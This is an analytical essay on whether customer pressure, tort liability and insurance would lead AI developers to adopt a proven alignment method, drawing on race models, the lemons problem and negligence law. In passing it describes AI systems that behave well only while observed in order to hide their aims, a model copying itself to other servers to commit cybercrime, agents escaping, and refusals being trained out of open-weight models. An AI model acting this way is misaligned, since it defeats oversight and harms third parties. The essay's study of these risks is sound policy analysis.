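# Would markets, liability and insurance make a proven AI alignment method standard?

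## The claim and what it assumes

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developer or user intends, including when nobody is checking. Developers do much of this today by training a model further after its main training run. People or other models rate its answers, and the developer adjusts it to produce more of the kind they rated highly. But raters cannot mark down a flaw they don't recognise, and a system that behaves well only when observed will still get good ratings. Researchers are therefore looking for methods that still work on systems more capable than the people supervising them.

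A proven alignment method, as the term is used here, is a way of building aligned AI that competent people other than its developer agree works on the most capable systems of the day. A method that worked on last year's models does not count if it fails on this year's. Some optimists hold that once such a method exists, every serious developer will have to use it. They expect customers to avoid products built without it, courts to make holdouts pay for the damage they cause, insurers to charge holdouts more or refuse to cover them, and holdouts' reputations to suffer. If the optimists are right, governments could fund the research and leave adoption to these pressures. Otherwise, someone also has to see that developers adopt the method.

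### The alignment tax

How readily developers adopt an alignment method depends on its alignment tax, the extra money, time or lost performance involved in making a system aligned. Wiktionary traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The entry *Alignment tax* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, describes two extremes. With no tax, alignment doesn't reduce performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, alignment removes all of the performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI at all. According to the entry, the truth probably lies in between. It also reports Christiano's two ways of dealing with the tax, which are to find actors willing to pay it or to do research that lowers it. The optimists rely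 mainly on the first, claiming that market and legal pressure would make developers willing to pay where goodwill may not.

A simple inequality helps to keep the pressures apart. A developer interested only in its own returns adopts the method when

T < S + R + L

where T is the tax, S is what the developer itself expects to lose to an AI that acts against it, R is the sales and goodwill it would forfeit by going without the method, and L is what it would save in damages and insurance premiums. Most of the argument about markets, liability and insurance concerns R and L. A military laboratory has very little of either, which leaves S to do the work.

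T may also be negative. Some alignment researchers argue that it already has been, because the feedback training described above made GPT-4 both better behaved and far more useful than the raw model, and the leading developers all adopted such training because they could not compete without it. If future methods share that property, companies would adopt them without pressure from courts or insurers. But that training taught the model both to answer questions, which made it useful, and to refuse some of them, which users often see as a drawback. A company might also have gained more performance by spending the same money on capability alone, in which case alignment still came at the expense of performance. And even if alignment work improves products on average, the easiest dangerous system may still be easier to build than the easiest safe one. A negative T is a real possibility for particular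 techniques, but it is a poor assumption to make about a method nobody has yet seen.

### The optimists

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who went on to work on alignment at OpenAI, made the most forceful case for the claim in 2023. He argued that the binding constraint on deploying AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) could turn out to be the ability to align it. He expected public indifference to end as suddenly as it had with Covid. In February 2020 the people worried about the virus despaired that nobody was listening, and a few weeks later the United States was in lockdown. He expected the response to AGI to be just as clumsy, with a panicky public and government obstructing any release whose developer could not show a convincing alignment solution. He also doubted that a company's board would approve a launch while newspapers reported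 that many experts thought it could go badly wrong. Even leaving aside the risk of extinction, he argued, no firm could use a much stronger model across the economy without some assurance that it would obey the law. He thought an alignment solution would still be enormously valuable if the barrier arose in only half of the possible futures.

Customers play a modest part in Aschenbrenner's argument, which relies at least as much on officials, journalists, employees and the national security establishment. He also required the solution to be clear enough to command a consensus. In a companion post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, he guessed that the field would by default end up in an ambiguous situation, where developers would have to either gamble on release or hold back. One reader objected that commercial pressure rewards companies for fixing the faults buyers notice, and that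 a company that fixes only those may convince itself its system is safe.

Matthew Barnett, a researcher on AI forecasting, came to a similar view from ordinary economics. Assuming that the technical problem gets solved, he argued that customers and regulators would shape AI values more than developers would, because companies that ignore their customers lose them to companies that don't. He saw this already in GPT-4 and found no reason for it to stop at some threshold called AGI. He granted that the scale of AI training favours a few firms, which weakens competition, and that a government might take over development altogether. A further difficulty is that a market that gives customers what they want delivers AI that obeys them, including those who want to do harm.

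In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, and to stay under human control mainly because of market forces. "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense," they write. Organisations try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a robot that ran red lights or stole paperclips when told to fetch them as fast as possible would be sent back for repair long before anyone let it run a factory. Their idea of control includes audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and strict limits on what a system may access, with only a limited role for alignment. Their argument therefore supports the view that markets reward safety, but only partly supports the view that markets would spread an alignment method.

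Narayanan and Kapoor also describe ways their optimism might fail. The gains from AI could be so large that competitors race each other and skimp on oversight. A firm could be so powerful that its eventual bankruptcy would be little comfort, because it might do wide damage as it failed. An obscure user's agent could escape and copy itself. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that companies in steamboats, mining and meatpacking raced to the bottom on safety while they could push the costs onto others, and stopped when regulation made them bear those costs. They think self-driving cars are a case where buyers and regulators reward the careful firm. Their contrary case is social media, where nobody could link particular harms to particular products, so companies had little reason to change. They expect less of a race between countries, since the victims of a careless deployment mostly live where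 it happens. They leave out military AI because it involves secret capabilities and needs its own analysis.

### Would one developer's solution spread?

The most direct argument on this point is in the comments under Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), where Aaron Scher criticised the position of Tom Davidson, a co-author. The note asked whether the United States should merge its leading AI efforts into one. Its authors leaned against a merger, partly because they thought races to the top on safety would offset some of the races to the bottom. Davidson is a senior research fellow at Forethought, which studies the consequences of advanced AI, and a former researcher at the British government's AI Security Institute. Scher works on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism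 about alignment.

Scher compared each project that builds AGI to someone drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are misaligned AIs. A single bad draw could be catastrophic, so fewer draws are safer. If each draw carries a 5% risk, a figure he used for illustration, five independent draws carry a combined risk of about 23%. He thought that an aligned system arriving three months before a misaligned one would add little safety, because destroying is easier than defending.

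Davidson replied that a single responsible developer could find a solution and share it, and if it was commercially viable, rivals could no longer claim that alignment was impossible. He would prefer five projects, two of which had solved alignment, to one project with a two-in-five chance of having solved it. The disagreement is about whether two aligned systems can contain three misaligned ones. Davidson's preference follows if they can, but if they can't, the three misaligned systems determine the outcome.

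Scher granted a 75% chance that a solution, once found and shared, would meaningfully reduce the risk of catastrophe, but he doubted that companies would share it. Sharing would mean giving valuable intellectual property to competitors, and over the previous year he had seen companies share little of the safety research that was relevant to their products. Davidson accepted that firms had commercial reasons for secrecy and suggested that a developer might instead profit by proving to the world that its AI was aligned, in a way that other laboratories could not replicate, and winning business from them. But that would reward the developer without making the method available to others. The more customers will pay for alignment, the stronger the developer's reason to keep the method secret, a worry Aschenbrenner had himself raised in a footnote.

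Scher expected a small effect on buyers, like that of labels advertising a company's environmental and social record, and observed that hardly any customers had cared when OpenAI's safety team disappeared. Davidson answered that users of an aligned AI benefit personally, unlike shoppers who choose a supplier with a good record, and that customers had so far had no selfish reason to care. Scher then doubted that 500 people, or perhaps anyone, could verify the technical argument that one family of systems was aligned and another wasn't. Davidson said this is normal and the public could defer to a safety institute or a regulator.

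Davidson has the stronger argument on verification. Customers do not need to check an AI system's alignment themselves, just as airline passengers do not check the engineering of a plane. But they need a body to defer to that has access to the systems and a reputation for honesty. That body has to establish both that the method works and that a given developer used it in full.

A later reply in the thread is harder to answer. It argues that an advanced model with hidden aims would probably behave well in everyday use to conceal them, so customers would have no bad experience to react to. This is a serious objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's ladder of trust, since a deceptive system would climb every rung. They regard deception as an engineering problem that testing can handle. Another participant thought that buyers might still pay to avoid a rare betrayal if laboratories had caught systems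 carrying out such plans in tests. If so, demand for alignment would depend far more on published test results than on customers' own experience.

### The chain of conditions

Put together, these arguments show what has to be true for a proven method to become standard without a government order, and for that to be enough:

1. The discoverer discloses the method, or competitors can copy it.
2. Developers can bear its tax.
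3. Buyers, courts or insurers can tell who uses it.
4. They reward the users or punish the holdouts accordingly.
5. Those beyond their reach cannot do catastrophic harm.

The conditions depend on one another. A tax that a comfortable market leader accepts may be too high for a firm a few weeks behind it, which is why economists' models of races matter here. A high tax also makes detection more important, because a developer gains more by announcing the method and quietly leaving out the expensive parts. Buyers, courts and insurers can partly substitute for one another. An insurer may inspect what a customer cannot. A court can order a company to produce its records, but only after the damage is done, and liability has little effect on a firm that cannot pay damages.

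The last condition has no counterpart in most product safety. If 95% of carmakers fit a better brake, the roads are safer, and the remaining 5% do harm in proportion to their sales. With very capable AI, a single holdout might do far more harm than its market share would suggest. Davidson limited his optimism for this reason. He thought that the good apple would win by a large margin at the capabilities of late 2024 and for a few years after, but that the balance could reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. An older essay, *AGI in a vulnerable world*, describes a way this might happen, in which software leaks, individuals get much more computing power, and unsafe AGI turns out to be much easier to build than safe AGI. That difference in difficulty is the alignment tax, and no customer or insurer can press these individuals to bear it.

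### Loss of control, misuse and the people harmed

What those people would do with a proven method depends on the type of danger. Nearly every operator wants to avoid loss of control, in which an AI acts against the wishes of whoever runs it. A general does not want weapons that choose targets against orders, and a fraudster does not want software that empties his own account. Operators may misjudge the risk, or accept it because they fear a rival, but they have a reason to align their AI even where no court can reach them.

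Misuse is harm that an AI does by obeying a user who wants the harm. Aligning the AI with that user makes misuse easier. A developer can train a model to refuse, and an aligned model will then follow the developer over the customer, but this protection is limited. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a model asked to write a persuasive email. The request doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, because the criminal purpose lies in how the attacker combines innocent-looking tasks. They conclude that the main defences have to be outside the model, in email filters, secure browsers and the screening of orders for dangerous biological material. Users can also train the refusals out of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. If everyone adopted the proven method, there would be much less to fear from runaway systems, but misuse could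 still be a serious problem.

Commercial pressure on a developer also depends on who is harmed. If an AI agent deletes its owner's accounts, that is customer harm, meaning harm to people who bought or used the product. The customer can complain, cancel the subscription and warn others, so a developer that wants to keep its sales has reason to respond. If the agent breaks into a stranger's network while doing its owner's work well, that is third-party harm, meaning harm to people who had no dealings with the developer. The owner may be satisfied, and the stranger has no subscription to cancel. Unless a court, an insurer or a regulator steps in, the developer suffers little beyond bad publicity.

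## What economic models predict about customers and reputation

Economists who study product safety usually start with a market in which buyers know how dangerous each product is and nobody else gets hurt. Suppose an AI service would be worth $100 to a business if it never failed, but the business expects failures to do $20 of damage to its own records, so it will pay at most $80. If a $5 safeguard halves the damage, the business will pay up to $90, and the developer gains $5 after covering the safeguard. The developer keeps adding safeguards until another dollar of precaution prevents less than a dollar of harm, which is also the best stopping point for society. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the conditions for this result. The company and its buyers must have accurate information about the risks, and buyers must act rationally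 on a preference for safety.

In such a market, a proven alignment method would spread as soon as it prevented more customer harm than it cost. Real AI markets differ in several ways, most of which weaken the pressure to adopt it.

### Buyers who cannot tell

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof analysed markets in which only the seller knows the quality of the goods. His example was used cars, where bad ones are called "lemons". Suppose half the AI systems on sale are aligned and worth $100 to a buyer, the other half are unaligned and worth $60, and buyers can't tell them apart. Buyers will offer the average value, $80. If an aligned system costs $85 to supply, its developer loses money and withdraws it. Only unaligned systems remain, and the price falls to $60. Buyers would have paid more than $85 for an aligned system, but no seller could convince them that theirs was aligned.

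Askell and her co-authors, all then at OpenAI, expected AI buyers to be in roughly this position because neural networks' decisions are hard to explain. Buyers could wait to learn from failures which systems are unsafe, but some failures may be irreversible.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) gives a more mixed picture. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.) Everyday reliability is fairly visible to customers, because public benchmarks measure how often models invent facts and reviewers report bad code. The consequences are much harder to foresee for a business that builds a model deep into its operations. Alignment is mostly hidden from customers, since a deceptive system would behave well in ordinary use.

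A proven method reduces the lemons problem, because a buyer then needs to know only whether the developer applied it in full, which an auditor could check. A warranty could also help, because it costs a developer much less to offer one if its product rarely fails.

### Harm to people outside the sale

Even a perfectly informed customer pays only to avoid the customer's own losses. Trout sorts accidents by who suffers and by size, with examples from AI:

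| | Customer harm | Third-party harm |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows a model's faulty advice and suffers a minor loss | A model reproduces a stranger's copyrighted work |
| Rare, sudden and above $100 million | A coding agent puts a bug into a core technology platform, and systems shut down widely | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes |

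Market pressure is strongest in the top left of the table. Invented facts put customers off, so a developer that eliminated them would win business. Trout expects companies to work hard on this problem without prompting. Pressure is weakest in the bottom right, because preventing a rare and uncertain catastrophe gives a developer little to advertise. Many of the worst alignment failures belong there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that incentives weaken when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

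Optimists can reasonably reply that the training that stops an agent from deleting its owner's files may also stop it from breaking into a stranger's network. If so, customers who pay for their own protection also protect everyone else. But this works only if developers can't adopt just part of the method. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley", in which a system is aligned enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but not enough for the release to benefit society. A developer that can apply only the part of the method its customers notice may end up there.

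### What changes once someone has proved the method

Safety research is expensive, and companies must pay for it early. Because rivals can copy the results, a company that pays for a discovery captures only part of its value. Trout's review also finds that when safety research is a fixed, upfront cost, more competition reduces it, because each company has fewer sales over which to spread the cost. These are reasons to expect too little alignment research, but they matter much less to the adoption of a method that already exists.

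Once one developer has proved the method, the money spent on finding it is a sunk cost, and rivals need only pay to fit the method to their own systems and then bear an ongoing alignment tax. Easy copying, which discouraged the research, now helps the method spread. An article in Lawfare describes AI knowledge as leaky because rivals quickly copy, distil and reverse-engineer each other's work. But imitating what a model can do is easier than working out how its developer made it trustworthy, so the discoverer might keep the method secret for longer than it keeps a lead in capability.

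The running tax that customers will support depends on how much revenue comes from buyers who can tell which developers use the method and will leave those that don't. Suppose a developer has revenue of $1 billion a year and the method costs 5% of revenue, or $50 million. Its rivals have adopted the method and earn the same margins. If such buyers account for 30% of the developer's revenue, refusing the method costs it $300 million in sales. If they account for 3%, refusing costs $30 million in sales, and the developer is better off losing them than adopting the method. Adoption can pay only if these buyers account for more than 5% of revenue.

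In practice the threshold is higher, because a developer that loses a customer also saves the cost of serving that customer. If it keeps a fraction *m* of each dollar of sales after that cost, the break-even share is 5% divided by *m*. With a margin of 50 cents on the dollar, the break-even share is 10%. A share of 30% is enough unless the margin falls below about 17 cents, but 3% is too small at any margin.

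A small group of careful buyers can support one aligned supplier without changing the rest of the market. Suppose four developers each have $1 billion in revenue, 3% of it from careful buyers, and a margin of 70 cents on the dollar. The first to adopt the method wins all $120 million of the careful buyers' business, including $90 million from rivals. That $90 million adds $63 million in profit, which exceeds the cost of adopting, about $55 million. A second adopter would win half of the $120 million and earn $42 million in profit from it, less than its cost of about $52 million, so it stays out and the method does not become standard.

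These calculations assume that other buyers don't mind the method. If the tax makes the model slower or weaker, they will notice even if they know nothing about alignment, and some will leave the adopter. The share of careful buyers matters most in the calculation. It can't be derived from theory, but experiments on buyers give some idea of its size.

### Competition and reputation

More competition can make companies more or less careful about safety. Trout's review finds that companies compete on safety when buyers can see how safe products are and the products are close substitutes. They may even spend more on safety than it is worth. When products are poor substitutes, companies behave more like monopolists and save money by taking less care. Economists and lawyers disagree about how easily AI customers can switch. According to the Lawfare article, AI has few of the network effects that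 would protect an early leader. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, expect customers to become tied to agents that have learned their habits.

Buyers who can't tell how safe a product is have to rely on the company's reputation. Trout reports that reputation works less well as the number of companies grows or their products become more alike. This is probably because companies protect their reputations to protect their future profits. Fierce competition shrinks those profits, so each company has less to lose, and buyers have more track records to follow. Easy switching between companies therefore improves safety when buyers can judge it but may reduce it when they can't, which makes a trustworthy certificate more valuable.

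Companies short of money may also take less care. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company that mainly fears going bankrupt through poor sales takes less care than one that mainly fears a ruinous accident. An AI start-up that is quickly using up its investors' money is probably the first kind of company. There is little evidence on the effect of competition itself. One study found that more concentrated industries invested more in controlling pollution, but later work contradicted it.

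Reputation can also belong to a whole industry. Customers often know more about an industry's record than about a particular product, so a careless company benefits from its competitors' good behaviour, and its accidents harm them. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American operators realised that a failure at any plant could ruin them all, and they began to inspect one another. But when the plant's owner sued the manufacturer and damaging facts about both began to emerge, other nuclear companies pressed the two to settle. A shared reputation gives companies a reason to police each other, though they may not start until after a disaster, and it also gives them a reason to keep failures quiet.

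### Care as a collective action problem

Askell and colleagues argue that competition may leave AI companies in a collective action problem, where all would be better off if all took care but each expects to gain by cutting corners. Suppose a company earns *a* if it and its rival both take care, *b* if it alone does, *c* if only the rival does, and *d* if neither does. If it thinks the rival will take care with probability *p*, taking care is rational when

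pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

The five factors that favour cooperation follow from this inequality:

- high trust, meaning a high *p*
- a large shared gain when everyone takes care, meaning a high *a*
- low exposure, meaning that a company loses little by being the only careful one (a high *b*)
- low advantage from exploiting a careful rival, meaning a low *c*
- a large shared loss when nobody takes care, meaning a low *d*

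A cheap proven method works mainly by raising *b*, the payoff to a company that takes care when its rival does not. In an illustrative case, a careful company gets 10 (*a*) if its rival is also careful and 2 (*b*) if not, while a careless company gets 8 (*c*) if its rival is careful and 4 (*d*) if not. A company then takes care only if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will. If *b* rises to 3.5, the threshold falls to 20%. If *b* rises above 4, the company should take care whatever its rival does, as the optimists expect. Proof also makes it easier for companies to trust each other, because it is easier to check whether a rival uses a known method than whether it is being "responsible".

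If the method is expensive, *b* stays low and the company needs some assurance about its rivals. Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, which also gain from being first, don't race to the bottom because regulation, liability and markets together make them bear more of the cost of failure. That supports the optimists' general idea, but not the view that customers alone could prevent such a race. Askell and colleagues also admit that their game is too simple. Real companies choose how much care to take, and may not know whether a rival has kept its word. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly also find it easier to cooperate than companies in a one-off game.

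### Racing models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the number of competitors affects how much capability they can give up for safety. In the model, *n* teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Enmity between teams, *e*, ranges from 0, if they don't care who wins, to 1, if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

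Consider teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. The cut also adds a risk of ε to the 1/*n* chance that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if that figure is 1 or more. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2 and face an 80% chance. If the two teams halve their enmity, they choose full safety. Giving teams more information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous than this, because a leader that knows a rival is close has more reason to cut corners.

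The model doesn't include a proven alignment method, but one is easy to add. If each unit of safety reduces speed by *k* units instead of one, *k* acts as the alignment tax and the formula becomes *s* = μ/(ken). With five teams at full enmity and μ equal to 1, halving the tax raises safety only from 0.2 to 0.4. The tax must fall to a fifth of its original level before every team takes full precautions, and it must fall further if there are more teams.

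Newer models lead to similar conclusions in other ways. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that when the same resources are split among more firms, the firms spend less on safety and more on speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they all race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

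*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two firms share a risk of disaster whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. Both hold back out of self-interest if the risk is high enough, and race if it is low. Faster progress on safety favours restraint, though in the main version of the model it never rules out racing. A proven method would bring safety level with capabilities and remove the danger, but only while it kept working on stronger systems.

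Race models cannot show how customers would respond, because they mostly leave customers out. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan excludes customer services from what laboratories try to maximise. Product-safety models include customers but usually leave out any prize for arriving first. The results of race models also depend on how large that prize is. The Lawfare article argues that AI competition has no finish line and that racing ahead often speeds up rivals, while Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers sometimes do better than pioneers. Choi and colleagues show that firms may even wait too long, hoping to learn from a competitor's release. Gan's baseline includes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, taken from a published scenario, and Gan presents the numbers as illustrations. The models are useful for judging the direction of a change's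 effect, but not for predicting how many developers would adopt a method.

### Do optional methods slow only the cautious?

Some advocates of regulation think an optional safety method could make matters worse. Cautious developers would adopt it and slow down, while reckless ones would skip it and progress faster. Better models attract investment and help build their successors, so this advantage would grow until a reckless developer led the field.

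The argument is much stronger if the method takes half of a developer's computing power than if it takes 5%. Gan assumes that a laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. At that rate, a developer that gives up 5% reaches any given level of computing power about two weeks late, and one that gives up half is six months late. Two weeks would rarely decide who leads, although a small gap could grow if AI speeds up AI research.

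It also treats caution as a fixed trait. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players responded to what their opponent had just done, and that those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A cautious developer that starts to lose may therefore drop the method rather than keep it and decline. The players had no customers or shareholders, so the experiment is better evidence that falling behind tempts people to take risks than of how often companies would take them. However, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can slow its competitors by credibly committing to safety. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, so one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

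Sales can reverse the argument, because a developer that adopts the method may keep revenue that a holdout loses. In the earlier example, the adopter has more money for research than the holdout if 30% of revenue is at stake, but less if only 3% is. The argument therefore holds best for an expensive method that few buyers recognise. A government could subsidise cautious developers, but *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that such subsidies do not reliably improve safety when rivals are nearly as cautious.

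## What legal and economic theory predicts about liability

Customers put little pressure on a developer to protect strangers, but strangers can sue, which gives the developer a reason to take care. In the inequality T < S + R + L, lawsuits raise L, the damages and premiums a developer saves by adopting the method. Trout finds that liability matters less for harm to customers, because buyers who can judge safety already pay more for a safer product.

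### How negligence and strict liability induce care

Under negligence, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand gave the classic test in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. If a precaution costs B, and without it there is a probability P of an accident doing harm H, then leaving it out is negligent when

B < P × H

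Economists usually refine this by comparing the cost with the harm the precaution would prevent, since few precautions remove a risk completely.

Suppose an alignment method costs a developer $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $2 billion accident from 5% to 1%. The method prevents $80 million of expected harm a year, which is more than it costs, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent and can expect to pay $100 million a year in damages. A developer that adopts it pays for the method and owes no damages if an accident still happens.

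Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. A company that adopts the method therefore also pays for the remaining 1% risk, which adds $20 million a year.

| Expected yearly cost | Without the method | With the method | Saving from adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Strict liability | $100 million | $70 million | $30 million |

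Both rules make adoption worthwhile. Adoption saves the developer more under negligence in this example because it frees the developer from all further liability. The difference disappears if courts hold a negligent developer liable only for accidents the method would have prevented. The negligent developer's expected damages are then $80 million, and adopting saves $30 million under either rule.

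Strict liability gives a developer a reason to release a risky system less widely, or later, and to keep looking for something better, because the developer pays for whatever harm remains. Under a negligence rule, a developer that has met the standard doesn't pay for that harm, so it has no such reason.

These figures assume that every victim with a good case wins it. If victims can prove fault only 40% of the time, a developer without the method expects to pay $40 million a year, which is less than the method costs, so it saves money by not adopting it. How strongly negligence law encourages adoption therefore depends heavily on how easily victims can show what the developer should have done.

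### What a proven method changes in court

To win a negligence case, a victim has to identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury. American courts do not accept "the company should not have built the system" as such a step. As long as nobody knows how to align the most capable systems, a developer can reply that it did what every competent developer does.

That reply fails once a method is proven, even if most of the industry has ignored the method. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which Hand decided in 1932. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the American east coast in 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed forecasts that would have sent a prudent captain to shelter. Only one tug line supplied radios, so they were not standard equipment, but Hand still held the tugs' owners liable. He wrote that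 an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

The optimists' scenario closely resembles this case. One company shows that a precaution works, the others don't adopt it, and a court makes them pay for the harm it would have prevented. But Hand also noted that a suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable. A method that doubled the cost of running a model would be much harder to call reasonable, so the alignment tax affects liability as well as adoption in the market.

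Victims could also sue under product liability law. In 1998 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many judges follow, recommended requiring victims of a badly designed product to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. A rival's model built with the proven method would be an obvious candidate for that alternative. The comparison also considers cost and usefulness, so the test for design defects works much like negligence. It applies only if the court accepts that an AI model is a product.

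Developers would still have defences. If the discoverer kept the method secret, other developers could not have used it, and if the discoverer sold licences, the price would be part of B. Others could argue that the method does not suit their kind of model. A developer that had adopted only the cheap parts could claim to use the method, and the victim would need its internal records to show otherwise. The victim must also show that the method would have prevented this particular accident. That rules out many claims over misuse, since an aligned AI may obey a criminal as readily as an unaligned AI would.

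Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology. Such a warning would make it harder for a developer to claim that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

### The case for strict liability

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil starts from the present situation, in which nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. (Tort law covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract.) Negligence would only require developers to follow well-established practices, which may not be enough. Strict liability would make them pay for the risks that remain and so reward them for finding new ways to reduce those risks. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for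 AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he gave the example of a laboratory that thinks releasing a system now carries a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. He wants it to wait six months if better tools for inspecting the system will be available by then.

Weil also thinks strict liability is easier to apply, since courts need not decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung saw tort law as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives, and feared that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil replied that strict liability discourages a product only when the risks exceed the benefits, and that governments can subsidise wider benefits directly.

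Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, has since argued for negligence because it is flexible enough for models that do many different things and takes better account of benefits the developer cannot charge for. For example, a medical discovery made with a model may help millions of people who never pay its developer. A developer liable for every harm but unpaid for such benefits may be too cautious. The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI Caused Harms* adds that many victims already have health or property insurance, so broad strict liability would make people pay twice for the same protection, the second time through higher prices. They would be worse off unless the gain in safety exceeded the extra cost.

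A proven method would weaken Weil's argument as it applies to adoption, because the method would become a well-established practice that negligence law could require. Strict liability would still spare victims from having to prove that a developer had applied the method badly, and it would give developers a reason to notice when the method stopped working on stronger systems. Under negligence, a developer might keep using a failing method because it still provided a defence in court. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a judge can reject that defence, but only if someone can point to a better precaution.

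A proven method could remove the legal basis for strict liability. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, Tsalidis (2026) argues that the rule for ultrahazardous activities should apply when the most powerful AI systems cause catastrophes. American courts generally reserve that rule for uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. If the method worked, developers could argue that AI no longer fits that description. If courts agreed, they would apply negligence instead, at about the time it became workable, unless a statute had already set the rule.

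### Harm larger than the company

Both rules assume that the company can pay. In a 1986 paper on the judgment-proof problem, the economist Steven Shavell analysed what happens when it can't. A judgment-proof company has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause, so it has too little reason to prevent that harm. When H is larger than W, the most the company can lose, it compares the cost of a precaution with P × W.

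*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, who applied the point to Anthropic in 2026. Ball imagined a criminal using one of Anthropic's models for a cyberattack that did $5 trillion of damage when the company was worth $800 billion. Anthropic would be insolvent long before it had paid for the damage, so Ball saw little incentive for it to prevent such a disaster if prevention was expensive.

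Suppose the chance of the disaster is 1%. The expected harm is then $50 billion, so society should want the company to spend $20 billion on a precaution that removes the risk. But the company expects to lose at most 1% of $800 billion, or $8 billion, so it would decline even if a court were certain to find it liable for all the harm.

Baker thinks "little incentive" is too vague and tries to measure the shortfall. Much of a company's value is goodwill that would vanish in a crisis, so he assumes that a company worth $800 billion would fail once it owed $400 billion. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of the $5 trillion disaster, society's expected loss is $500 million and the company's is $40 million. The company's incentive is therefore less than a tenth of what it should be, but its spending falls short by proportionally less because the first precautions usually achieve the most. In Baker's model,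 the company spends $13.3 million on safety, more than a third of the $35.2 million society would want. On the model's assumptions, that shortfall still leaves about $109 million of expected harm instead of about $9 million.

This softening helps less with a method that works only as a whole. A developer can do a third of the recommended testing, but if a third of an alignment method achieves nothing, a company with too little at stake will not adopt any of it.

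Trout notes that a company might take more care than the basic theory predicts if it expects that an accident would bankrupt it. Such a company pays for precautions partly with money that its victims would otherwise receive, so the precautions cost it less. This effect fades as the accident becomes less likely, so it gives little reason to expect extra care against rare catastrophes.

### What the developers could pay

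Whether a developer is judgment-proof depends on how much it owes in damages. In 2025 Trout considered damages of $20 billion, which he estimated was about the most commercial insurance could cover for one company. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, were in the low billions of dollars, and a few companies combined several such policies.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each have paid a $20 billion judgment, since each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions. Trout thought a sudden judgment of that size could bankrupt most of the start-ups, though investors might rescue OpenAI or Anthropic. He put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion and its yearly revenue at about $2 billion. Mistral, a French developer, was worth about $6 billion. OpenAI was worth $300 billion but was losing billions a year. Trout considered xAI safer because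 it had Elon Musk's backing and perhaps owned billions of dollars' worth of chips, although shareholders do not normally have to pay a company's debts.

The figures for Anthropic are now badly out of date. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that its quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion at the start of 2026 to $16.8 billion in the third quarter. At the end of June, Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with more cash than Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion.

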